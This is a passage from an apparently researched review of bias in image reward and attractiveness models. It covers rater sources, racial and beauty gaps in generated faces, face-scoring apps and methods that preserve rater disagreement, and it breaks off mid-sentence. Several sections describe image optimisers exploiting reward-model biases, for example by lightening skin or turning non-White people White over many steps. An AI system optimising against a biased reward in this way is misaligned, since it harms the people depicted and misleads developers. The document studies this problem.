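LAION-Aesthetics appeared to have a strong preference for darker skin when tested on generated faces, but not on real ones. HPSv2's preference reversed between the two. Xu attributes the results on generated faces mainly to how the generator renders different skin tones, and concludes that audits need real photographs. Real photographs are a good way to test how a model treats real people, but developers use reward models mostly on generated pictures, where a rendering quirk can affect which pictures they keep as much as a prejudice can.

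Xu's results are compatible with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues because the two experiments changed different things. Making a Black man's skin somewhat lighter doesn't make him look White. A reward model's scores could barely depend on lightness and still be higher for the hair and facial features that it associates with White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered measuring skin tone but decided against it, partly because skin tone leaves out hair texture and partly because lighting in generated pictures distorts it, a problem that appears in Xu's generated faces.

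An experiment like Xu's also differs from optimisation in procedure, because it scores edited photographs. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.10 points for a visible alteration and adds 0.03 for lighter skin. The lighter version of a photograph then scores 0.07 below the original and the darker version 0.10 below, so the penalty for editing hides most of the preference. An optimiser produces a whole new picture at every step, with no edited patch to penalise. It can raise the score by repeatedly lightening the skin and by exploiting any preference about other features. A bias that looks negligible in a single score can therefore have a large effect after 100 steps.

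### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is older than most of these reward models and has influenced image generators at an earlier stage, the selection of training data. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to select appealing pictures from a huge web collection. Stability AI then trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on those pictures. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) investigated whose ratings the predictor learned from and what it selects.

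| Training data | Pictures | Source of the ratings | Mean ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 210 |
| SAC | 146,372 generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

For most pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos, the label is one person's opinion. In SAC, the 50 most active people gave 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and weighted the three datasets according to his own "subjective taste".

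The ratings also measured different things. Schuhmann's stated target was how much people like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Voters on the photography site judged how good a photograph was for a contest with a set theme, so a 6 for a picture about fear and a 6 for a picture of the sky don't mean the same thing. AVA includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the AVA paper reported that unconventional work divided voters most. Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages, which discarded the information about disagreement.

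Researchers often keep only pictures with a predicted aesthetic score of at least 6.5, which leaves about 625,000 of the 1.2 billion in LAION's collection. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures above and below this cut-off. Captions above it mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians more often than chance would predict, and men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often. Captions are only a rough guide to who is in a picture, since people rarely write "white" when describing a white person. The comparison also doesn't control for the type of photograph. If professional portraits show women more often, a filter that favours professional work will keep more pictures of women even if it doesn't respond to sex.

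The researchers also scored artworks. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached the 6.5 cut-off, and none of those came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Many items in those collections are objects rather than flat pictures, which may partly explain this. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, known for realistic Paris street scenes, 208 passed, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism.

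### Contested targets and wrong measurements

The predictor has two separate faults. Its target is contested, because people can reasonably disagree about how much they like a picture, and the contest photographers and few hundred AI enthusiasts who supplied the ratings had no authority to decide for everyone else. Its score also mostly tracks photorealism, so it doesn't measure how much even those raters like a picture.

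Rankings can measure the wrong thing even when the target isn't contested. Whether a generated face has misshapen irises is mostly a matter of fact, but when participants ranked faces by fidelity, their rankings partly reflected attractiveness. This is an error even if every participant agreed on which faces were attractive.

Whether a choice is an error depends on the question the user was asked. The web app behind PickScore told users to click the picture they personally preferred, and *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the result as a dataset of general user preferences. A user who clicked the more attractive face therefore did what the app asked. A developer would be making an error by treating the resulting score as a measure of image quality.

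Researchers can test whether ratings measure the intended quality by holding that quality constant, as Mannering and colleagues tried to do with pairs of real photographs. Any consistent preference that remains must come from something else, and researchers can then try a different question, give raters more time or ask for separate scores. This test can't be used for a contested target, because there is no agreed quality to hold constant. In that case, the developer has to decide whose taste the model should learn and what to do with disagreement.

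Stricter quality control doesn't necessarily fix either fault. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of pictures sent for annotation, and kept a pair for training only if confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. The rest of the training data came from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had already made. Annotators first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. These rules remove careless answers, but also remove pairs that divide opinion and people whose taste differs from the artists'. A preference for attractive faces would pass both checks if nearly all annotators shared it.

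Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) allowed more for individual taste when hiring annotators for *Human Preference Score v2*. They could hire applicants who often disagreed with the quality checkers, as long as the applicants could explain their choices. But only one annotator ranked each group of training pictures, so the training data can't show which choices other people would have disputed.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can leave another in place. ImageReward's scores had the weakest link with attractiveness among the five preference models, yet optimising for them turned about three-quarters of the non-White people in the images White. A developer who had tested ImageReward only for a bias towards attractive faces would have missed this racial bias.

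## Generated faces and scoring apps in use

Image generators tend to produce attractive faces even when the prompt doesn't mention looks. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They gave every generator the same prompts, which asked for a face turned to the camera and named a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation. Some prompts left out one of these terms.

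The researchers then used three networks to score these faces and 89,435 photographs of real people. They had trained one network on SCUT-FBP5500's ratings and another on MEBeauty's. The third, SwinFace, predicts CelebA's tags, and they used its probability for "attractive" as the score. On average, the generated faces scored higher than the real ones with all three networks, by 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations.

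The size of this gap depends heavily on the comparison photographs. The SCUT-trained network scored generated faces 1.98 standard deviations above the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database, but only 0.06 above MEBeauty's photographs. SwinFace scored the generated faces well below the photographs in both MEBeauty and SCUT-FBP5500.

Human ratings gave a more consistent result. The researchers had 550 US adults rate 1,374 of the generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per picture. Each picture was an oval crop without hair, clothing or background. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

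Sexual attraction can't fully explain these ratings. Women who reported attraction to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women, and men who reported attraction to women rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men. This fits Wassiliwizky's suggestion that people rating faces often make a general aesthetic judgment.

### Where people and networks disagree

The networks and the human raters disagreed about several generators. The first column of numbers below shows the average of the three networks' results over about 1,900 pictures per generator, and the second is based on 20 to 59 pictures per generator.

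| Generator | Lead over photographs, networks (standard deviations) | Lead over photographs, people (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | −0.52 | 0.37 |

The networks' attractiveness scores for Midjourney's faces fell with each version, moving closer to those for ordinary photographs, but people found the later versions more attractive. Alvero and colleagues suggest that networks trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer generated faces appealing, though they didn't test this. A developer who used a face-scoring model to check whether a new generator still beautifies people could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

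Across individual pictures, the networks' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61. The researchers had chosen the SCUT-trained network in advance as their main measure, but its correlation fell just short of the 0.50 they had required. They therefore rely on human ratings for claims about what people find attractive, and use the networks mainly to compare generators and groups.

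The comparison with professional fashion models uses only the networks' scores. The fashion models scored higher than generated faces on average, but 23% of generated faces scored above the median fashion model, as did 37% of the faces generated from prompts for women. These percentages are rough because the networks' scores are inaccurate for faces from some generators.

### The racial gap

The three networks differ in which groups' faces they score highest. The SCUT-trained network ranked faces from prompts for White people first, while the MEBeauty-trained one ranked Korean faces first. But all three ranked Nigerian faces last, with Ethiopian and Black faces just above them. The two networks trained on attractiveness ratings also scored White faces above Black faces for every generator.

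This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be. SCUT-FBP5500's raters were in China, and by one account so were the people who tagged CelebA. The networks may reproduce their raters' biases, and they may all be inaccurate on the same faces.

More importantly, the White–Black gap was larger among generated faces than among photographs.

| Network | Correlation with human ratings | White–Black gap, photographs | White–Black gap, generated faces |
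|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT-trained | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty-trained | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| SwinFace | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The gaps are in points on each network's own scale, so they can't be compared across rows. A network that always deducted the same amount from Black faces would show the same gap in both columns, so the increase can't come from a fixed penalty.

The measured gap could still come from a difference in the network's sensitivity. The SCUT-trained network had no Black faces in its training data, so it may respond less to improvements in them. Suppose a generator makes both White and Black faces 1 point more attractive to people, but the network's scores rise by 1 point for White faces and only half a point for Black faces. The measured gap would grow by half a point, although the generator improved both groups equally. Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that their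 comparison can't rule this out. The objection applies less to the MEBeauty-trained network, whose training data included some Black faces.

Scores also vary more among generated faces than among photographs, with 1.53 times the variance under the SCUT-trained network and 2.79 times under the MEBeauty-trained one. Dividing each gap between groups by the spread of scores shows roughly how large it is relative to other differences between faces. By this measure, the gap still about doubles with the SCUT-trained network but grows by only about a sixth with the MEBeauty-trained one. The gap in points is more relevant to comparing generated people with real ones, and the relative gap to picking the best of many generated pictures.

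The researchers then tested whether measurable features explain the gap. When they controlled for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur, 94% of the gap remained with the SCUT-trained network and all of it with the MEBeauty-trained one. When they added 38 more features, including hair and make-up, 77% and 99% remained, respectively. Skin lightness alone therefore explains little of the gap. Similarly, recorded skin tone explained only part of the penalty for African features in Add Health.

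Alvero and colleagues conclude that aesthetic value attached to social categories fits the results better than isolated facial features do. But the scoring networks don't receive the prompt, so only what is visible in the picture can lower a score. The remaining score gap must come from something the controls measured badly or left out, such as details of face shape. The generators may well have learned to associate those details with words like "Nigerian". Faces generated as Nigerian scored lower than those generated as Black, and Mexican faces scored lower than Hispanic or Latino ones.

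The audit doesn't identify what happens inside the generators. Reward models that favour attractive or White faces are a possible cause, but each new release also changes the training data, the filtering and the network design. StyleGAN2, an older generator, was trained on a set of portraits called FFHQ. The two networks trained on attractiveness ratings scored its faces about 0.4 standard deviations above those portraits, and current generators' faces 1.25 and 0.87 standard deviations above them. Learning to imitate photographs may therefore account for only part of the effect. This evidence is thin because it includes only 211 StyleGAN2 faces, and because SwinFace scored them above the current generators' faces.

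### Looks and character traits

Generators also associate looks with character. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), researchers made 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts of the form "front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". The prompts covered happy, intelligent, sociable, trustworthy and their opposites, as well as "attractive", "unattractive" and no trait.

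The researchers cropped each picture to the face and used two networks to turn it into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. For each trait and demographic group, they calculated

$$L = \bar d_{\text{unattractive}} - \bar d_{\text{attractive}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance from the faces with that trait to the faces made with the word "unattractive" or "attractive". A positive $L$ means that the trait's faces look more like the "attractive" ones. Positive traits had positive values and negative traits had negative values in both versions of the generator.

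This resembles the halo effect that Gulati and colleagues found in human raters, but smiles and youth may produce much of it. The earlier study *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) reports that both "unattractive" women and women with negative traits tended to look older, smile less and wear less make-up. The p-values also overstate the certainty of the result, because the tests treat the 40,000 distances between 200 faces and 200 others as separate observations, although they come from only 400 pictures.

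The newer generator also seems to beautify women by default. When the prompt named no trait, the women Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated were closer to the "attractive" faces than to the "unattractive" ones, while the men were closer to the "unattractive" faces as measured by one of the two networks. Doh and colleagues didn't ask people whether the "attractive" faces were attractive, but Alvero and colleagues later scored the same pictures with their three networks, which all rated the "attractive" faces much higher.

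Appearance affected other software too. The classifier InsightFace recognised 84.8% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's "happy" women as women, but only 28.5% of its "unhappy" ones. Some of these errors could come from the generator, because the correct answer is taken to be the gender given in the prompt. But the generator can't explain most of them, since another classifier, FairFace, recognised 91.3% of the same "unhappy" women.

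### A hiring experiment

Attractive generated faces can also affect how people judge real ones. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four applicants, which let the researchers adjust for how strict each participant was. Participants then saw 20 more profiles, 12 of which showed the same real people to everyone. The other eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Each profile's written qualifications didn't change.

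The table shows how participants judged the twelve real applicants whom everyone saw.

| Faces in the other eight profiles | Advanced to interview | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| Attractive generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

After adjustment for strictness, seeing the generated faces lowered hireability ratings by 0.15 points and trustworthiness ratings by 0.17. The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness. For interviews, the reported odds ratio and p-value imply that the true drop could plausibly be from less than 1 to about 10 percentage points.

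The generated applicants' gains were smaller than the real applicants' losses. Profiles with generated faces advanced 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for profiles with ordinary photographs in the same slots. This difference could be due to chance. The generated applicants were also rated slightly higher for hireability and trustworthiness, and those differences were statistically significant.

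The experiment can't show whether attractiveness caused the effect. Earlier raters had given the eight generated faces an average of 5.75 and the eight ordinary photographs 2.99, but the two sets also differed in polish and in the ethnicities shown. A third group that saw photographs of equally attractive real people would have separated the effect of beauty from the effect of artificial images. The retouching was very light, so its lack of effect doesn't show that retouched photographs are harmless.

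The generated faces were also more attractive than typical output. Even GPT Image 1.5, the generator with the highest human ratings, averaged 5.16. Ordinary generated pictures in advertisements or on websites may therefore have a weaker effect, though people see them over a much longer period than one session.

### Face-scoring apps

Many apps and websites now score users' faces, some with models trained on human ratings. FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* describes a model trained on thousands of photographs rated by 60 people. Those numbers match SCUT-FBP5500, whose 60 raters were young Asian adults, but the company doesn't identify its dataset or describe its raters.

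The company recommends uploading three to five photographs for a "more objective" estimate. That would reduce the influence of lighting or a passing expression, but the estimate would still reflect the 60 people's taste. FaceAnalysis also tells users not to compare people across demographic groups. This is sensible advice, but scoring everybody on a single scale from 1 to 10 makes such comparisons easy.

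Other scores come from a formula. Perfect Corp, which sells face-analysis software, tells app builders to choose their own weights, such as 40% for symmetry, 30% for averageness and 30% for clear skin. With these weights, a face that gets 9 for symmetry, 5 for averageness and 6 for skin would score 6.9. With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, the same face would score 6.2. The score can change without anyone changing their opinion of the face, and no group of raters needs to have agreed with either number.

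The makers of *Beauty Scanner*, an App Store app, say it analyzes facial proportions and uses a mask based on the golden ratio. *Glow AI Scanner*, also on the App Store, rates masculinity or femininity, jawline, cheekbones and skin. As with Beauty.AI, the choice of features determines what counts as attractive. One app gave a NewBeauty journalist a low overall score because of her hairline, with a note that a still photograph can't capture expression, movement or presence.

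Several of these apps belong to "looksmaxxing", a movement of people trying to improve their looks through methods ranging from skincare to surgery. In *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, an opinion piece for MedPage Today, the nurse Davis Austria (2026) describes the movement's followers as largely teenage boys and cites an estimate of 200,000 downloads of the app Umax in one month. Neither claim comes from a survey of users. Austria tried Umax, LooksMax AI and PSL, and found that none meaningfully checked a user's age. All three advertised the same ideal of symmetrical faces, fair skin, light eyes and prominent bones.

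The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes sites that compare two users' beauty scores live while viewers mock the loser. Evaristo's *Site que transforma aparência em uma competição online gera polêmica* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Capricho, reports that one such site uses slang from the manosphere, a network of online men's communities.

### Evidence of harm

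The claim that these apps harm users is based mainly on the judgment of clinicians and psychologists. Austria cites Gene Beresin, a psychiatry professor who reports a spike in adolescent boys whose preoccupation with their looks has led to eating disorders or body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on perceived flaws. Such reports can reveal a new problem early, but they can't separate the apps' effects from those of social media or show whether boys who were already anxious are more likely to use the apps.

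Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, argues that a score of 4 from an AI system can feel like a scientific finding, while the same score from a person would feel like an opinion. An app's score could plausibly do more harm than an insult for this reason, but The Korea Times reports that no direct research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause restrictive eating or excessive exercise. There is also no direct evidence for another of Branley-Bell's concerns, that abusive partners could use low scores to control someone.

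A 2026 review cited by The Korea Times found that some looksmaxxing communities discuss extreme diets, drugs and cosmetic procedures. This finding doesn't show how receiving a score affects people. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a score or not, then compare how satisfied they are with their looks. Doing this with teenagers would raise ethical problems.

### TikTok's feed

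A platform can also use looks to decide who gets seen. In 2024, Kentucky sued TikTok and alleged that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm after an internal report noted a high volume of "not attractive subjects" in its main feed. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, quotes the unredacted complaint, and OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports the same allegation. TikTok replied that the complaint relied on misleading quotes and outdated documents taken out of context. The published extracts don't show how the company judged who was attractive.

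The claim that TikTok's app contains a face-scoring model has weaker support. 24 Horas' *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (2026) reports that a software engineer, Ayo Omolewa, extracted models from the app and found that one scores attractiveness, with a bias against darker skin and older faces. TikTok hasn't confirmed this. *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024), an independent study of the app, traced models that detect faces and predict age and gender. Even if the app does contain a scoring model, that wouldn't show that TikTok uses the scores to rank videos.

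### Feedback into later ratings

If generated faces and selective feeds change how people judge looks, they could influence the ratings that train later models. People would see the models' outputs, adjust their standards and then rate new pictures by those standards.

The hiring experiment supports one step of this process, since seeing generated faces changed judgments of real people, but it measured job prospects and trust rather than attractiveness. Older experiments cited by Alvero and colleagues found that seeing highly attractive people lowers later attractiveness ratings, but those experiments didn't use generated faces.

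This kind of contrast effect might do little damage to a dataset. If raters become stricter with everyone, the ranking of the faces stays the same, and the change matters only for decisions that use a fixed cut-off, such as whether to interview an applicant.

A change in taste would be more serious, and it could widen or narrow the racial gap in ratings. Suppose generators beautify White people most. If raters compare each person with others of the same race, real White people's ratings would fall most and the gap would shrink. If people instead learn to admire the kinds of face they often see beautified, the gap would grow. The average drop across twelve applicants can't show which of these happens.

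Participants who had already seen more of the eight generated faces didn't judge the next real applicant more harshly than those who had seen fewer. This counts against a steady build-up within one session, but the experiment gives little guidance about months of exposure, which could have a different effect.

HPSv3's training data already includes Midjourney users' choices among generated pictures. Those users could choose only among faces a generator had made, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn the generator's tendencies even if nobody's taste has changed.

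Models can also learn from generated pictures without any new human ratings. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* leaves the effect of training classifiers with synthetic faces to future research. Doh and colleagues tested existing classifiers on such faces, which shows how classifiers handle generated pictures but not what they would learn from training on them.

To test for the full loop, researchers would need comparable groups of people to rate the same real photographs several years apart, and a record of how many generated faces each person had seen. A lower average score with the same ranking of faces would suggest that raters had become stricter, while a change in the ranking would suggest that tastes had changed.

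## Training methods that keep disagreement

Instead of training a model on average ratings, developers who have kept the individual scores can train it to predict the distribution of scores, predict a particular person's score, or combine predicted scores using a rule other than the mean. These methods preserve differences between raters but do not remove biases the raters share.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

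The smallest change is to the label. Instead of a mean of 3.2, a face gets a list of the shares of raters who gave it each score from 1 to 5, and the network learns to predict all five shares. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Lightweight Facial Attractiveness Prediction Using Dual Label Distribution*, did this with SCUT-FBP5500 and SCUT-FBP. For each photograph, training minimises

$$\|\hat p - p\| + \|\hat r - r\| + \left(e^{|\hat y - y|} - 1\right)$$

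Here $r$ lists the actual share of raters who gave each score, $p$ is a smooth curve based on the mean and standard deviation of the ratings, and $y$ is the mean. Hats mark the network's predictions. If half the raters scored a face 1 and half scored it 5, $p$ peaks at the mean of 3, a score nobody gave, while $r$ still shows both groups.

The network's predicted means correlated at 0.9276 with the actual means on SCUT-FBP5500. When the researchers left the actual shares out of training, the correlation was 0.9272. They evaluated only the predicted means, so the experiment shows that predicting a distribution needn't reduce accuracy, but not that the network learned which faces people disagree about.

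Even perfect histograms of each face's scores don't show who disagrees with whom. In the two-group example, 60% of raters gave face X a 7 and face Y a 5, and 40% gave X a 4 and Y an 8, so 60% preferred X. Suppose instead that 40% gave X a 7 and Y an 8, 20% gave X a 7 and Y a 5, and 40% gave X a 4 and Y a 5. Both histograms stay the same, but 80% of raters now prefer Y.

### Distributional preference learning

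Comparisons don't come with a histogram, because each rater only picks a winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 to estimate a spread anyway. In its simplest version, the reward model gives each item a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single score, and training fits both to people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

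where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two faces have the same mean, but one divides people ($\sigma = 3$) and the other doesn't ($\sigma = 1$). Against a face with a mean 2 points higher and $\sigma = 1$, the uncontroversial face wins 8% of comparisons and the divisive one 26%. Divisive items win surprisingly often against strong opponents and lose surprisingly often to weak ones, and the model can learn this without knowing who the raters are.

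A large $\sigma$ indicates that the choices depend on something missing from the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity. The developer can then optimise more cautiously, for example by ranking items by a low percentile of their scores. With 60% of raters in group A, the tenth percentile is 4 for X and 5 for Y, so Y comes first. If group B made up only 5% of raters, the tenth percentile would not reflect its low scores for X, and X would come first.

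The method shares some of a histogram's limitations. The formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, so it can't show that the people who like one face dislike the other. A large $\sigma$ can also come from careless choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method estimates the distribution accurately.

### Learning one person's taste

A personal model predicts one user's scores, usually from a few faces the user has already rated. An early example, *Some like it hot* (2015), combined features of the photographs with collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of people with similar past ratings. The photographs helped most when a user had rated only a few faces. Lebedeva, Guo and Ying later used a network to estimate facial attributes and selected the ones that mattered most to each person. Their predictions correlated with a person's ratings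 at 0.54 after training on 15 faces and at 0.61 after training on 35.

These figures are lower than the 0.93 for average ratings, but an individual's ratings are harder to predict because they are noisier. In SCUT-FBP, people's repeat ratings correlated at 0.727 with their first ones, so even a perfect model of a rater's taste would correlate at only about 0.85 (the square root of 0.727) with a single round of that person's ratings.

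In *MetaFBP*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) used meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. They first trained a network on each face's most common score, so that it would learn which features matter to most people. Then, for one rater at a time, they adjusted a small part of the network to a few of the rater's scores, had it predict others, and updated its starting point so that the next adjustment would work better.

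The table compares the result with a common model, which learned only the raters' shared preferences. Each new user rated one, five or ten faces at each of five score levels.

| Faces rated by the new user | SCUT-FBP5500, common model | SCUT-FBP5500, MetaFBP | US faces, common model | US faces, MetaFBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.807 | 0.264 | 0.511 |
| 25 | 0.781 | 0.806 | 0.387 | 0.501 |
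| 50 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.474 | 0.499 |

MetaFBP's large lead with five rated faces nearly disappears with 50, even though 50 ratings give more information about a person's taste. This is probably because Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the common model in the same way, and doing so on five faces made it worse. MetaFBP hardly improved with more ratings, so much of its accuracy probably comes from shared taste. The test also included only 20 users for SCUT-FBP5500 and four for the US faces.

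*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 2,501 raters of the London Set. The model describes each face with eight numbers and each rater's taste with four. A network calculates those four from a few of the person's ratings. The average opinion correlated with a person's ratings at 0.590, the same level Grandas and colleagues found for these data. After 20 ratings from the person, the personal model reached 0.622. For faces new to the model, the correlation rose from 0.416 to 0.441.

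If ratings follow a normal distribution, raising the correlation from 0.590 to 0.622 means the model puts about 71% of pairs of faces in the person's order instead of 70%. The share of variation explained rises from 35% to 39%. If private taste makes up 31% to 49% of stable taste here, as in the experiments with repeat ratings, the model captured very roughly an eighth to a quarter of private taste.

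On SCUT-FBP5500, Higashi found no meaningful gain from personalisation. This fits MetaFBP's small lead after 50 ratings, but not its large lead after five. The results probably differ because Higashi's baseline predicts the average opinion without any fine-tuning.

Higashi also asked what kind of differences between people a personal model has to represent. For faces, the model only had to let people give more or less weight to the same features. Letting them reverse a preference added almost nothing, and only 1.6% of the London Set's raters had tastes opposite to the population's overall. For one set of artworks, by contrast, 28% of raters had the opposite preference to the population on the main dimension, which ran from abstract to figurative. Another group of raters disagreed much less about the same artworks.

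If preferences about skin tone follow the pattern for faces, personal models would often weaken or strengthen a shared preference for lighter skin but seldom reverse it. Higashi didn't test skin tone separately.

### Personal reward models

People's tastes differ more over pictures in general than over faces. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026), about 200 people rated 5,077 generated pictures, from portraits to food photography, with 15 ratings per picture. The researchers trained a reward model, PAMELA, that takes as input the picture, its prompt, the user's demographic details and a list of numbers learned for each user. For a new user, the model finds the five training users whose liked pictures are most similar to the new user's and blends their numbers.

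PAMELA correctly predicted which of two pictures a new user had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives each picture the same score for every user. HPSv3 wasn't trained on these ratings, so personalisation may not explain the whole difference. A better test of personalisation uses only pairs that two users ordered in opposite ways, because a model that scores pictures the same way for everyone can get at most 50% of these right. PAMELA got 61.4% right for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users.

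Maerten and colleagues then used the model to rewrite prompts for six of the training users and asked people to choose between the resulting pictures. Pictures tuned to the viewer's own taste had an Elo rating of 1065, pictures tuned to someone else's had 1038, and untuned pictures had 1016. At these ratings, viewers would choose their own version over someone else's 54% of the time and over the untuned one 57% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over untuned pictures therefore didn't depend on matching the viewer's taste. Pictures optimised for HPSv3 were less popular than untuned ones, with a rating of 959.

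Other methods need less training data. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a user's own weights for several existing reward models from a few choices between pictures:

$$R_u(x) = \sum_k \lambda_{uk} R_k(x)$$

where $\lambda_{uk}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives to reward model $k$. For invented users with known weights, this predicted choices better than the best single reward model. But if every model in the mix gives higher scores to White faces, so does every combination with positive weights. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead has a model infer a user's criteria from past choices and write them out before judging new pictures. Written criteria have the advantage that a user could read them and object.

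Tests on text show that personalisation is hard to measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions. One answer in each pair met criteria specific to that user, and the other avoided them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic, without any information about the user, partly because the two answers also differed in general quality. Human judges rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

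The researchers also tested four personalised reward models and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on these pairs. They had trained the models on a different dataset, drawn from people's choices between chatbot answers on the site Chatbot Arena.

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, pooled | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
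| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

GPO and VPL beat the pooled model by 6 to 10 points on two topics but not on the arts, and PAL did no better than chance. The benchmark has only one question per user, which puts methods designed to learn from several choices by the same person at a disadvantage. Adding a user's raw history lowered the accuracy of general reward models. When another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level.

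### One output per annotator

If the same people label many items, one model can learn to predict each person's labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model to label hate speech and emotions in social media posts. The model processed the text in layers shared across annotators, then predicted each annotator's labels with a separate output layer. Training counted errors only on the posts each annotator had labeled, so annotators didn't need to label every post.

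About three of the 18 annotators labelled each post in the hate-speech data. The trained model predicts all 18 labels and takes a majority vote, which reduces the influence of who happened to see the post. It did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels in all seven tasks. The spread of its predictions also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty, so a developer could use that spread to decide when to ask a person or make no prediction.

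This approach needs a lot of data from each person. The hate-speech annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while MEBeauty's raters scored about 116 faces each. SCUT-FBP5500 has thousands of scores from each rater, but only 60 raters.

Grouping annotators can help when data is limited. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per cluster. On subjective text tasks, this worked better than training on majority labels or training one output per annotator. Such a model could separate groups A and B without data on raters' age or ethnicity, if enough raters had scored the same faces. But tastes may not fall into clear groups. Higashi found a continuous range of tastes among raters of artworks, with no separate minority.

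### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict individual opinions, its user can choose whose opinions count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The model fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would judge a new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

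In one study, 18 moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries for judging whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries that matched the makeup of the dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The study's model predicted individual jurors' judgments with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

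The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. A developer could also try several juries and keep the one that gives the desired answer. Gordon and colleagues describe the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". Their system does make the choice visible, because it shows how each juror voted and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

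Face-rating datasets offer a narrower group of jurors. SCUT-FBP5500 has no older European raters, so it can't provide a jury of them. MEBeauty includes demographics for only a minority of its raters, so its juries would have to come from that minority.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) changes the goal of training instead of the membership of the jury. It first sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a reward model $R_g$ for each group $g$. It then trains the language model, $\pi$, to raise the average reward of whichever group is least satisfied:

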